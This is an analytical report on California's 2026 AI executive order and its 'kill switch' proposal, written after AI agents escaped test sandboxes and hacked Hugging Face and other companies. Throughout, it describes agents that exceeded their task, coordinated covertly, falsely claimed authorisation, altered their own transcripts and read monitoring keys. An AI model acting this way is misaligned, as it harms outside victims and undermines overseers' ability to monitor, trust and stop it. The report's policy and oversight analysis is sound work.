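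Lawmakers can still change that definition by amending the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 and also opposed SB 53. In August, however, the company called for the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

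## Did the incidents cause the order?

The incidents were part of the cause. They are the best explanation for Newsom's request to widen incident reporting, and probably for his return to the kill switch he had rejected in 2024. They explain the timing less well. Newsom signed the order on 18 September, more than eight weeks after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face hack. In the ten days before he signed, warnings from inside Anthropic made AI risk a national story, and Newsom approved the audit laws that much of the order puts into effect.

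Federal inaction and Newsom's likely run for president in 2028 also played a part, but both long predate the hack. Only Newsom and his staff know how much each reason mattered, so everyone else has to judge from what he wrote, when he acted and what he had done before.

### What Newsom cited

In the signed text on the State of California's website, Newsom describes the incidents without naming them. He writes of AI agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to hack other companies. "Collectively" almost certainly refers to OpenAI's agents, because Anthropic's worked alone. The hacks that went undetected for months were Anthropic's, so he seems to have had both companies in mind. He also mentions apparent attempts to make bioweapons, which are unrelated to agents leaving their sandboxes.

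By Newsom's own account, the incidents led to calls for action, and he was responding to both. He calls the hacks the "backdrop" to "my recent actions" just after describing his signing of the audit bills. He then writes that these revelations prompted many Americans, including some AI company leaders, to call for slower development and stricter rules. After that, he says that the state should "respond swiftly to the recent developments".

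His press office was more direct, describing the order in a release the same day as "directing actions to address the dangers of recent AI incidents". The release mentioned "the Hugging Face attack" twice, once as an example of those incidents and once as an example of what companies should have to report.

The release is less precise than the order itself. For example, it says outside bodies might "write safety plans" for AI companies, but Newsom asked only about having them verify the companies' own plans.

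### How news coverage described the link

In *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026), a CalMatters guest commentary of 2 October, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky writes that Newsom acted while "explicitly citing recent AI incidents, including the Hugging Face hack". That is true of the press release Tsipursky links to, but not of the order itself.

The Santa Monica Daily Press reprinted the commentary on 12 October. Its version, CalMatters' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), is bylined "Cal Matters", so a reader could easily mistake an outside contributor's opinion for CalMatters' reporting. In its summary, the newspaper also goes further than Tsipursky did by describing California as acting "to prevent AI incidents like the Hugging Face hack", when Newsom had only asked for advice.

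CalMatters reporter Kuang gives a fuller account. She describes Newsom's "change of tune" as a response to "growing public alarm" about catastrophic harms, such as an AI-made bioweapon or a power grid failure. She adds that he had been trying for some weeks to respond to several incidents involving both OpenAI and Anthropic. Her account most closely matches the order, in which Newsom alludes to both companies' agents and to bioweapons.

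Her weakest point is her claim that alarm was growing, for which she cites no poll. Her other evidence, including a "panic" over a researcher's resignation, shows that people were paying attention to AI risk more than it shows how many were worried or whether that number had risen since July.

Wright wrote on CNN that Newsom's announcement "highlighted" the OpenAI hack, which is accurate as a description of the announcement. He also connected the governor's statement to anxiety that researchers and executives at the leading AI companies had helped create.

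Other outlets made more modest claims. China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026) describes the order as "following a series of safety and security incidents", without saying whether the incidents caused it. *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options* (Ruskin, 2026) introduces the order as one that focuses on two AI oversight laws. This is a fair description of the order's first two instructions, but a reader who started there might not think of the hack.

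### From the July disclosure to the order

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the hack on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July. That month, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies called on the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to Platformer. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer.

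In August, while the Legislature was still in session, a state official told lawmakers that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. But CalMatters' *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped* (2026) reports that the last major deal Newsom sought from the Legislature was about wildfires. He tried and failed to reduce what utilities must pay when their equipment starts a wildfire.

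This is some evidence that the hack alone was not enough to cause the order. If it had convinced Newsom by itself that state law needed urgent changes, August would have been the time to press lawmakers for them. But he may have thought it was too late to draft a good amendment, and the fullest accounts of the hack came out only on 26 August, a few days before the legislative session ended.

Those accounts alarmed people in the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack a "wakeup call" because the agents had cooperated so well, and worried that AI systems might coordinate better and much faster than humans. Platformer's columnist concluded that the industry was begging for a slowdown. Investors complained that the leading companies were attempting regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that suit them and hold back their competitors.

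On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in seven posts on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. By 13 September, the thread had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog. That was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's well-known earlier resignation from OpenAI.

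Coxon's former colleagues mostly agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Because he still works at Anthropic, his warning is hard to dismiss as the complaint of a disgruntled employee.

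Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident the day after Coxon resigned. By 12 September, Amodei had published a letter in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities. He called for outside monitoring of AI companies and said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Within days, several other industry leaders endorsed his call for a slowdown. The blogger paddo criticized the letter as a plan to keep building.

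President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". Newsom signed both audit bills the same week. In an interview Politico published on 17 September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special session on AI. He signed the order the next day.

### What the incidents explain

The order's request for a wider reporting rule is the clearest sign that the incidents influenced it. Newsom wanted a definition "covering recently reported incidents", probably because the hack had shown that SB 53's definition was too narrow.

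Outside audits and a kill switch were proposed before the incidents, in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The incidents gave him the kind of evidence he had wanted then, which probably helps explain why he returned to those ideas.

Newsom had already signed two orders on AI in 2026, both before the hack. The order of 30 March, announced in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), dealt with how the state buys and uses AI. The order of 21 May dealt with workers whose jobs AI might disrupt. Newsom was already at odds with Trump over AI when he signed them, but he didn't ask in either for a way to shut down frontier models. In September he turned to AI agents that escape their developers' control. The incidents, and the warnings that followed, are the most obvious reasons for the change.

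The incidents are a weaker explanation for the date. The hack was already famous in July, and eight weeks is a long time to wait after an emergency. The timing makes more sense if Newsom was responding to the reports of 26 August, because three weeks is not long for his staff to draft an order and agree on deadlines with state agencies. The dates alone don't show whether those reports would have been enough to prompt the order without Coxon and Amodei.

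### The warnings from inside the labs

The order's timing fits the warnings better than the incidents. Newsom signed it ten days after Coxon resigned and about a week after Amodei's letter. He also borrowed some of the industry's language. The order refers to calls "to pace the development" of AI, wording similar to the title of the July letter. In the press release, he said AI chief executives were "begging for regulation".

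But Newsom didn't adopt their main demand. Amodei wanted AI development to slow down, and Newsom neither ordered a slowdown nor asked the Government Operations Agency to study one. The agency's later proposal on recursive self-improvement is closer to Coxon's concerns than anything in the order.

The warnings match the order more closely on outside monitoring. Amodei asked for it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would commit to it, according to Kuang. Support from two of the biggest AI companies probably made it much easier politically for Newsom to propose putting inspectors inside them. In 2024, he would have had to impose audits on several large companies that were fighting SB 1047. Companies may still object to the details, especially if a law gives inspectors access to unreleased models.

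The warnings were also partly connected to the incidents. Clark and Perez both had the hack in mind when they argued for more time. Coxon's complaint was broader and he might have resigned anyway, but he posted it seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when the public had been reading about AI agents breaking into companies. Without those stories, his posts might have drawn much less attention. Newsom describes the calls for slower development as a result of the revelations.

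That makes the hack an indirect cause of the order's timing, even if the resignation was the immediate cause. We can't tell from this how much the hack contributed, because prominent researchers had warned about extinction for years before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

### The audit laws

Routine follow-up to new legislation accounts for much of the order. Two of Newsom's three instructions concern SB 813 and AB 1405. He had signed both laws only the week before, so he could hardly have told an agency to speed up work on them any earlier.

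The Legislature was already considering both bills when the hack happened, so Newsom could have signed a short order about auditors in September 2026 even if no AI agent had escaped its sandbox. That order would probably have attracted little notice outside Sacramento.

The two bills don't explain the rest of the order, such as the proposals for compulsory auditors, a kill switch and a wider definition of a reportable incident. The incidents may also have helped the bills become law, since Newsom presents the hacks as the background to his signing them, though he doesn't say he would otherwise have vetoed them.

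### Federal inaction

Newsom blames Trump and Congress in both the order and the press release, and the complaint has some substance. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as his press office pointed out. The White House had prepared an order that would have set up a voluntary framework for government agencies to vet AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Calif. Governor Signs Order to Prepare Workforce for AI Disruption*. Trump abruptly postponed signing it on 21 May, the same day Newsom signed his order on workers. *California Gov. Newsom Signs AI Executive Order to Shield Workers* reports that Trump feared the federal order would hold back American companies in their competition with China.

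This is a good reason for a governor to act. If Washington had required companies to report loss-of-control incidents, California would have had less need to fix its own definition. But it doesn't explain the timing well, because Newsom had been making the same complaint for months. In December 2025, he responded to a federal order on AI by accusing Trump of being too busy with corrupt deals to protect the public (Governor of California, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, 2025). He used the contrast with Trump again in March.

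Newsom's choice of measures came mostly from California's own bills and from the incidents. Federal inaction doesn't explain that choice, because a state could fill a gap left by Washington in many ways, such as testing models itself, making companies liable for damage or hiring more investigators.

Trump's response to the September warnings may have slightly affected the order's timing. Company leaders asked for a slowdown and the president called it a conspiracy, which gave Newsom an unusually good opportunity to present himself as the one taking the warnings seriously.

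### The case that it was politics

Critics who see the order as political have plenty of evidence. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) called Newsom a "presumptive presidential candidate" and counted him and Illinois governor JB Pritzker among the Democratic contenders "seizing on AI alarm". The conservative site Townhall ran Jeff Charles's criticism under the headline *Gavin Newsom Mandates AI 'Kill Switch' While Bashing Trump* (Charles, 2026). "Mandates" is wrong, but "Bashing Trump" is fair, since the release begins by describing Trump and Congress as "asleep at the wheel" and doesn't mention the Hugging Face attack until several paragraphs later. Newsom's office opened its next announcement, five days later, with "While Donald Trump remains unplugged".

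The strongest case that Newsom acted for political reasons rests more on what he risked than on tone. In 2024, he vetoed a kill switch and compulsory audits when approving them would have meant a fight with some of California's most powerful companies. In 2026, when many of those companies were asking for regulation, he signed an order that required nothing of them and left his successor to meet its deadlines for the audit laws. He had known about the hack since July and could have asked for changes to SB 53 while lawmakers were still in session, but he waited until the subject was at its most popular and put "kill switch" in the headline.

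Parts of the order also look like standard campaign material. In the recitals, Newsom boasts that no state has taken "more aggressive action" on the safety of technology. The announcement of his May order on workers (Governor of California, 2026) contains nearly the same sentence. The September recitals also include a passage on sharing AI's economic benefits with workers, which is unrelated to agents hacking. Newsom issued the order eight days after a press conference in Sausalito where he signed 13 bills to protect children from technology. A sceptic could reasonably see the order as one more announcement in a series, made newsworthy by the hack.

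This is persuasive about the presentation and some of the timing, but less so about the substance. By September the regular session was over, and Newsom couldn't change the law by himself. An order asking for recommendations was one of the few things he could do quickly. He set the deadline for 16 November, when he would still have some weeks left in office. The recommendations could then form the basis of a special session, as Kuang pointed out. Newsom had also signed SB 53 in 2025, before any of these incidents, so his interest in frontier AI wasn't new.

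The political explanation also depends on the incidents. Curi wrote of seizing on alarm, and the hack and the warnings had created much of that alarm. Newsom was already a national rival to Trump in March and May, but he didn't propose a kill switch then. A candidate seeking popularity would also have had little reason to request a technical change to the definition of a critical safety incident, which few voters have heard of. That request makes more sense as a response to a problem the hack had exposed.

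Newsom's behaviour after the order is more useful evidence than his press releases. He kept asking for a special session, and in December he promised another order "amplifying" the new AI safety bills, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). This is only weak evidence that he wanted more than a headline in September, because a presidential candidate would also have good reason to keep pushing for AI safety measures.

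## Would a kill switch have stopped these incidents?

A kill switch by itself would not have stopped the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI could already shut its agents down, and it began doing so on 19 July, within six hours of an alert. But Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days earlier. Anthropic's four incidents had also ended before the company noticed any of them.

A rule about when to shut agents down might have prevented the hack, though. OpenAI's staff caught agents exceeding their permitted limits two weeks before the hack and let the test continue.

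### Four things a developer can switch off

"Kill switch" suggests a single button, but it could mean any of these:

- Ending particular runs. The agents stop, but the model is still available and anyone with access can start new ones.
- Cutting off a model's access to tools and networks. An agent acts through the software that carries out its commands, so without that software it can write text and do little else.
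- Withdrawing a model from service, so that neither customers nor employees can use it.
- Locking away the weights, the files that make up the trained model. Nobody can run the model without them.

All four depend on the developer controlling the computers that the model runs on. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the models kept running on computers under OpenAI's control and sent commands over the internet, so OpenAI could have ended the attack without touching Hugging Face's servers. It would lose that ability if an agent copied the weights to a machine OpenAI didn't control.

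In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, a "full shutdown" means stopping the training of a covered model and stopping the operation of that model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controls them. Derivatives include plain copies and versions that someone has trained further. According to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown before they started training a model. They would also have had to describe in detail the conditions in which they would use it, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

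That definition usefully covers training, when OpenAI's agents first got online. But it covers only a full shutdown, which for GPT-5.6 Sol in July would have cut off OpenAI's customers as well as the agents taking ExploitGym.

Newsom's order doesn't define the kill switch or specify what a verifier should measure. A sensible test might be to measure how long it takes for every agent to stop, then check whether anything can restart them.

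The November recommendations are more specific. As the Governor of California describes them, companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down.

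The state's power to order a shutdown would have made no difference in July. OpenAI never refused to stop its agents, and state officials could hardly have ordered it to stop an attack the company hadn't noticed. The duty to demonstrate a shutdown is more relevant, because OpenAI was slow when it had to carry one out.

### Would it have stopped the Hugging Face hack?

On 26 May, agents first reached the internet in a way OpenAI hadn't intended. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came 54 days later, on 19 July, eight days after agents had entered Hugging Face's servers. The alert was about odd use of credentials on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI described as "unusual identity-related API call activity", according to Fortune. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face hack only while investigating the attack on its own systems.

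Nobody at OpenAI would have had a reason to use a kill switch on 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face, even if California had required one from January 2026 and OpenAI had built one that could stop every agent in a second.

OpenAI did have warnings during the 54 days, however. Staff saw an agent going online in late May, and on 27 June responders traced suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run that OpenAI then left going. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, emphasizes that OpenAI saw agents escaping and let its testing continue. A better kill switch wouldn't have fixed these failures to act on a warning, but a rule that such a warning must end the run might have.

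OpenAI used a kind of kill switch on 5 July, when it took Artifactory offline after the outage and cut the agents' main route to the internet and to each other. Two days later it restarted its hacking tests with a rebuilt copy of Artifactory, and within hours an agent was online again. The shutdown had worked, but OpenAI ended it before making the environment safe. A law that only required companies to have a kill switch would still have let them restart at any time.

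OpenAI may have restarted so soon because it misread the problem. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its running page about these events, that it first understood even the Hugging Face hack as primarily a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. Someone who thinks the problem is a flaw in a file server will repair the server, and won't think of turning off the model unless they also suspect it.

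One event during the hack resembled a partial shutdown. On 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including one of the main coordinators, but the rest continued the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not establish what had ended those runs, which limits the evidence. Still, it suggests that ending the most active runs isn't enough when the remaining agents can read the same notes and continue the work.

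A faster shutdown would have helped most on 19 July, when OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping runs. The UK's AI Security Institute needed less than an hour in an incident later that month, though it had far fewer agents to stop. If OpenAI had been as quick, it would have stopped its agents before they read its stored passwords and keys or took full control of an underlying server.

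### What OpenAI shut down afterwards

OpenAI went much further once it knew what had happened. It said in its 28 July update, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), that it had deactivated Internal Model 1, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. This is close to the most drastic kill switch short of deleting the model.

Locking up the model that behaved worst was reasonable, but OpenAI still had other models that could behave in a similar way. The agents that attacked OpenAI on 19 July ran on a different unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face hack, was still available for outside testing, and the UK institute was running it between 25 and 28 July.

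OpenAI also restricted tests of frontier models that could run code or reach outside tools, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, which credits The Verge. eWeek concludes that this closed the pathway behind the breach, but it did so only for as long as the restriction lasted. OpenAI will eventually have to make these tests safe enough to run again, because a company can't learn much about an agent's hacking skill without letting it run code.

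OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Pausing made sense because OpenAI suspects that reinforcement learning rewarded some of the behaviour behind the hack, and continuing it unchanged could have made the next model worse.

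These measures show that OpenAI could stop runs, cut off tools, lock away a model and delay training without any law requiring it to. But OpenAI took them after a public scandal, so they are weak evidence that a company would do the same in response to an ambiguous alert with a release date approaching.

OpenAI's new monitoring is aimed more directly at the gap in July. According to eWeek, the company is expanding its checks on models' written reasoning and adding classifiers, programs that inspect a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. If these measures work, they would give staff a reason to use the switch during an attack.

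### What a shutdown leaves behind

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done on other people's machines. Programs it has started can keep running, and passwords it has stolen still work until their owners change them.

By 13 July, OpenAI's agents had footholds at Hugging Face, on Modal and in an account at another company. Shutting down every agent that morning would not have removed those footholds, and Hugging Face would still have needed to lock down its systems. OpenAI would also still have had to work out whom to warn, which took it until 20 July even with Hugging Face's help.

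The malicious package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published on PyPI is an even clearer case. Once it was on the site, other people's computers could install it until PyPI took it down, whether or not the agent was still running.

A shutdown plan should therefore cover outsiders as well as the developer's own machines. It should include a record of what each agent has accessed or changed and a way to reach the people affected quickly. California's term "risk-containment protocols" is broad enough to include these measures, whereas "kill switch" encourages people to think the job is over when the agent stops.

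In Anthropic's other three incidents, nothing was still running by the time anyone looked. In the January incident, a fault in Anthropic's set-up kept blocking the agent's command to give up. An ordinary test of the command would probably have found the fault. The command was for the agent to use, not its supervisors, but a kill switch that nobody has tested may also fail.

### The case for requiring one anyway

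OpenAI's performance on 19 July is a good argument for drills. Companies rehearse fire evacuations because people waste time in a real emergency without practice. An outside verifier could start a drill without notice and time the response, including how long it takes to find someone with the authority to act. A company that had only a paragraph in a policy document would find this test hard to pass.

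A legal duty could also settle who decides. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that other staff had seen in May, and in June the decision about the run fell to whoever was on call. OpenAI's technical report includes a plan to centralise and strengthen incident response, which suggests that the company sees the problem too. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk managers, similarly argues that it matters what evidence triggers the shutdown powers proposed in California and Congress, who has authority to act and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

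The trigger is probably the most valuable part. A developer could decide in advance that if an agent scans or enters a system outside its task, the whole test stops until a named senior person approves a restart. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The person in charge might still have approved a restart too soon, as OpenAI did on 7 July, but they would have had to do so under their own name and with the evidence about the message board available to them.

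The case for a kill switch gets stronger if future agents spread to other machines or try to avoid being stopped. The agents in July showed little sign of trying to avoid being stopped, but their access was more worrying. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read keys, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with such access might be able to interfere with monitoring or the kill switch, even if it was only trying to finish a test.

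A kill switch would therefore have to be separate from the systems that agents can reach. OpenAI similarly concludes that security controls in general must be robust and independent of one another. It would be better to build and test the switch while agents are still fairly easy to stop, because it may be too late to find its weak points during an incident with a model that resists.

This argument is limited because people should rely on a kill switch less as models become more capable, even though it would also become more useful. If an agent had copied its weights to a rented computer abroad, its developer could pass every shutdown drill and still be unable to stop the copy.

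### Objections

Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of the protest group Stop AI, thinks people wouldn't use the kill switch because they would never believe the time for it had come. She argues in the Daily Bruin's *Gavin Newsom’s executive order increases AI oversight, proposes ‘kill switch’* (2026) that humans rely on AI too much to notice when it has gone too far.

The hack supports her conclusion more than her reason for it. OpenAI's staff investigated the June warning, understood a good deal of it and decided that it wasn't serious enough to stop work. They made that mistake themselves, without handing their judgement over to an AI, and fixed triggers exist to prevent such ordinary human mistakes. Anthropic's new monitor goes further by blocking an agent's action and ending the task before it alerts a person, so nobody needs the courage to interrupt an expensive test.

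Automatic switches can also raise false alarms. The initial filter in Anthropic's search for further incidents flagged roughly one transcript in 50, and nearly all of those turned out to be harmless or much less serious than the four known incidents. Anthropic designed that filter to miss as little as possible, so a live monitor could flag fewer transcripts. But if a switch interrupted even a small fraction of harmless work, staff would be tempted to turn it off. The risk of false alarms is a reason to use the mildest measure first, since ending one test wastes a few hours of computing, while withdrawing a public model could disrupt thousands of businesses.

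Sizemore would rather have courts block new models until they have independent safety guardrails. She points to Florida, whose attorney general asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI in September. A ban on developing new models could have prevented the hack, since Internal Model 1 was still in testing, but a ban on releasing them would not have, because OpenAI never planned to release it. A development ban would also stop a lot of harmless research, and the hack alone doesn't show that such a ban is necessary, since properly isolating the test might have been enough.

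Others the Daily Bruin interviewed at UCLA were more favourable. Sanford Williams, a law lecturer, called the shutoff a promising step but thought something as important as AI needed federal regulation. He has a point about emergencies that cross state lines. California can order a company based in the state to stop a model, but has much less power over a developer in another country.

The hardest objection to answer concerns openly released models, whose weights anyone can download. Once thousands of people have a copy, neither the developer nor the state can turn them all off. A criminal could run a copy with its safeguards removed, and the developer's kill switch would not affect it.

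Openly released models also help defenders. Hugging Face's staff used one, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) notes the irony that an American model hacked an American company and a Chinese one helped defend it. If every country had banned models that developers can't recall, Hugging Face would not have had the tool it fell back on.

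SB 1047 dealt with this by limiting the full shutdown requirement to models the developer controlled. That is fair to developers who release their weights, because they can't shut down copies they don't control, but it doesn't reduce the risk from those copies. For an open model, the most important decision is whether to release it at all, and developers would have to base that decision on testing beforehand.

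None of this is a strong argument against a switch for closed models. Every model that attacked outsiders in these incidents was running under its developer's control, except in the UK case, where an institute was running the agents in a government test. A rule that covered only developers' own closed models would therefore have covered every incident described here but the UK one. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, sets aside the "thorny questions of open weight systems" and still expects more such incidents, because future models may also find unknown flaws and use them to break into systems.

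### Limiting what agents may do

Another approach is to focus less on stopping agents and more on what they are permitted to do. In the CalMatters commentary that the Santa Monica Daily Press reprinted, Gleb Tsipursky calls Newsom's measures the right direction but wants California to make "delegated authority" a central part of AI safety. He means the permissions and decision-making power that a person or organisation gives an AI system to act for them without asking for approval at every step.

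This has an advantage over a kill switch because it applies before anything goes wrong. If OpenAI had given each agent its own Artifactory login instead of a shared one, with access only to the packages that agent needed, the agents would have had a much harder time finding each other, and nobody would have had to notice them and react.

Clearer authority might also have helped in Anthropic's tests. In replays of the April run, the model usually claimed to have authorisation, but acknowledged that it had none when Anthropic asked who had authorised it. Requiring the agent to name the person who had approved an attack on a new target, and using software to check the answer, could have stopped it at that point.

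Written limits alone would have done little to stop the agents at OpenAI. Many of them attacked Hugging Face knowing that the attack was outside their task, and one treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation. Tsipursky himself stresses that the agents found a way to communicate that their designers hadn't intended. Agents that can find such gaps can also get around permissions that exist only as instructions or depend on flawed software.

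Companies would therefore need to enforce limits on an agent's authority with technical controls, such as narrow credentials, a network that blocks everything not on a list, and human approval before the agent gets access to anything new. Most of these are standard computer security measures, but companies are tempted to skip them because they make agents slower and less useful. They would still have been more likely than a kill switch to prevent the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI didn't know it should use one.

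## Would outside audits and wider reporting have caught them?

An outside auditor who could see OpenAI's internal alerts might have caught the problem before 10 July, when agents found the Hugging Face credentials, but a yearly audit probably would not have. A duty to report loss-of-control incidents would have helped only if it covered near misses and had a short deadline. Anthropic could not have reported the break-ins on its side because nobody there knew about them, but an auditor could have found the open internet connection that made them possible.

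California's new audit laws wouldn't have guaranteed any of this, because an AI company can ignore the auditors they create.

### The two audit laws

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, nine days before the order. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as any person, company, university or nonprofit that audits an AI system on someone else's behalf. An independent verification organisation is an auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them.

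Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant needs enough technical staff and a way of handling conflicts of interest, and it can't be controlled by the company it assesses. That company may pay it at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations, for reasons such as misleading audit reports or lapses in their own computer security.

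AB 1405 deals with auditors in general. It requires the agency to set up a registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

SB 813 expressly lets developers build and run AI systems without an audit, so the phrase "new audit requirements" in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) could mislead. An early version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to get an audit anyway. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant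 but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

Lawmakers had previously put compulsory audits into bills on health software, companion chatbots and frontier models, then taken them out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill's July version, attributes these failures mainly to the lack of rules on who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent and competent. SB 813 and AB 1405 were meant to supply those rules first. Setting up the profession before requiring audits is sensible, but it left California with no audit duty in the year when AI agents started breaking into other companies.

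SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and application rules, and Newsom's order brings that deadline forward by eight months. The order also sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the first duties under AB 1405, 13 months before the registry is due. Neither SB 813 nor the order sets a date for designating the first verification organisation.

### What the order and the November report would add

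Newsom asked about three further measures relevant here: placing verifiers inside the labs, having outsiders check the safety documents companies file, and making companies report loss-of-control incidents that cause no mass harm.

Checking a safety framework could mean confirming that a company follows it or judging whether it is any good. The wording of California's order suggests the second, since the checks would follow standards that a verification organisation considers adequate. That would be a big change from SB 53, under which each large developer writes its own framework.

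The agency's November report goes further on timing. According to the Governor of California's summary, companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. A duty that began only at release would have missed both the first message board, which OpenAI's agents set up during a training run, and Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never meant to release.

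The report also calls for wider incident reporting. The governor's office summary gives no new definition of a reportable incident and no deadline. The hack shows that both would matter a lot.

In July, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any departures from the law, and how well the developer's internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

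### Three outsiders and six days

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent audit of the hack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of AI models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and a copy of the main message board. In return, it could remove any non-public information from what they published.

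After the first visit, they asked how OpenAI had put its data together, which led to a second. They then pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back to look at a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on this third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of an agent's name. An auditor who made a single visit could easily have published that mistake.

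Their report showed that hundreds of agents had worked together and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had disclosed neither fact in July. They also found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had managed in places to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. The tampering was small in scale, and the agents didn't seem interested in changing their written reasoning. Still, an auditor who relies on a company's logs needs a copy that the agents can't reach.

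The investigation has large gaps, most of which follow from its terms. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the May incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of its investigation and its plans for repairs. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did in far more detail than why the company had let it go on. They also didn't check OpenAI's own report, the source for the late May sighting, and didn't see it before publication.

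The AI agents that did much of the analysis presumably ran on OpenAI's models, since the free credits were for its service. If so, OpenAI's models were helping to investigate closely related models. Nothing suggests that this biased the results, but an auditor would ideally repeat the work with another developer's model. OpenAI might well refuse to give that model access to its transcripts.

OpenAI's power to redact seems to have done less damage. The investigators' private report contained over 100 excerpts from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, and they paraphrased others. They state at the top of the public report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions unless they note it. Future auditors could include the same kind of statement, which lets readers know whether a redaction matters without revealing what was removed.

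### What an auditor could have seen before 10 July

An auditor with the right to read every internal incident record could have told the leaders handling the July outage about the message board that another team had seen in May.

A yearly audit would have needed luck to catch the incidents. About nine weeks passed between 8 May, when an agent first tried to get online through Artifactory, and 10 July. An audit at a random point in the year would have had about a one in six chance of falling in that period. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June, would require checks twice a year, which would raise the chance to about one in three.

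An audit before May could still have found the weak points, since Artifactory's internet connection and shared login were presumably already there. But an auditor who asked only whether the sandboxes had a direct internet connection would have been told, correctly, that they didn't. To find the indirect route, an auditor would have had to try to get out of a sandbox, as the agents did.

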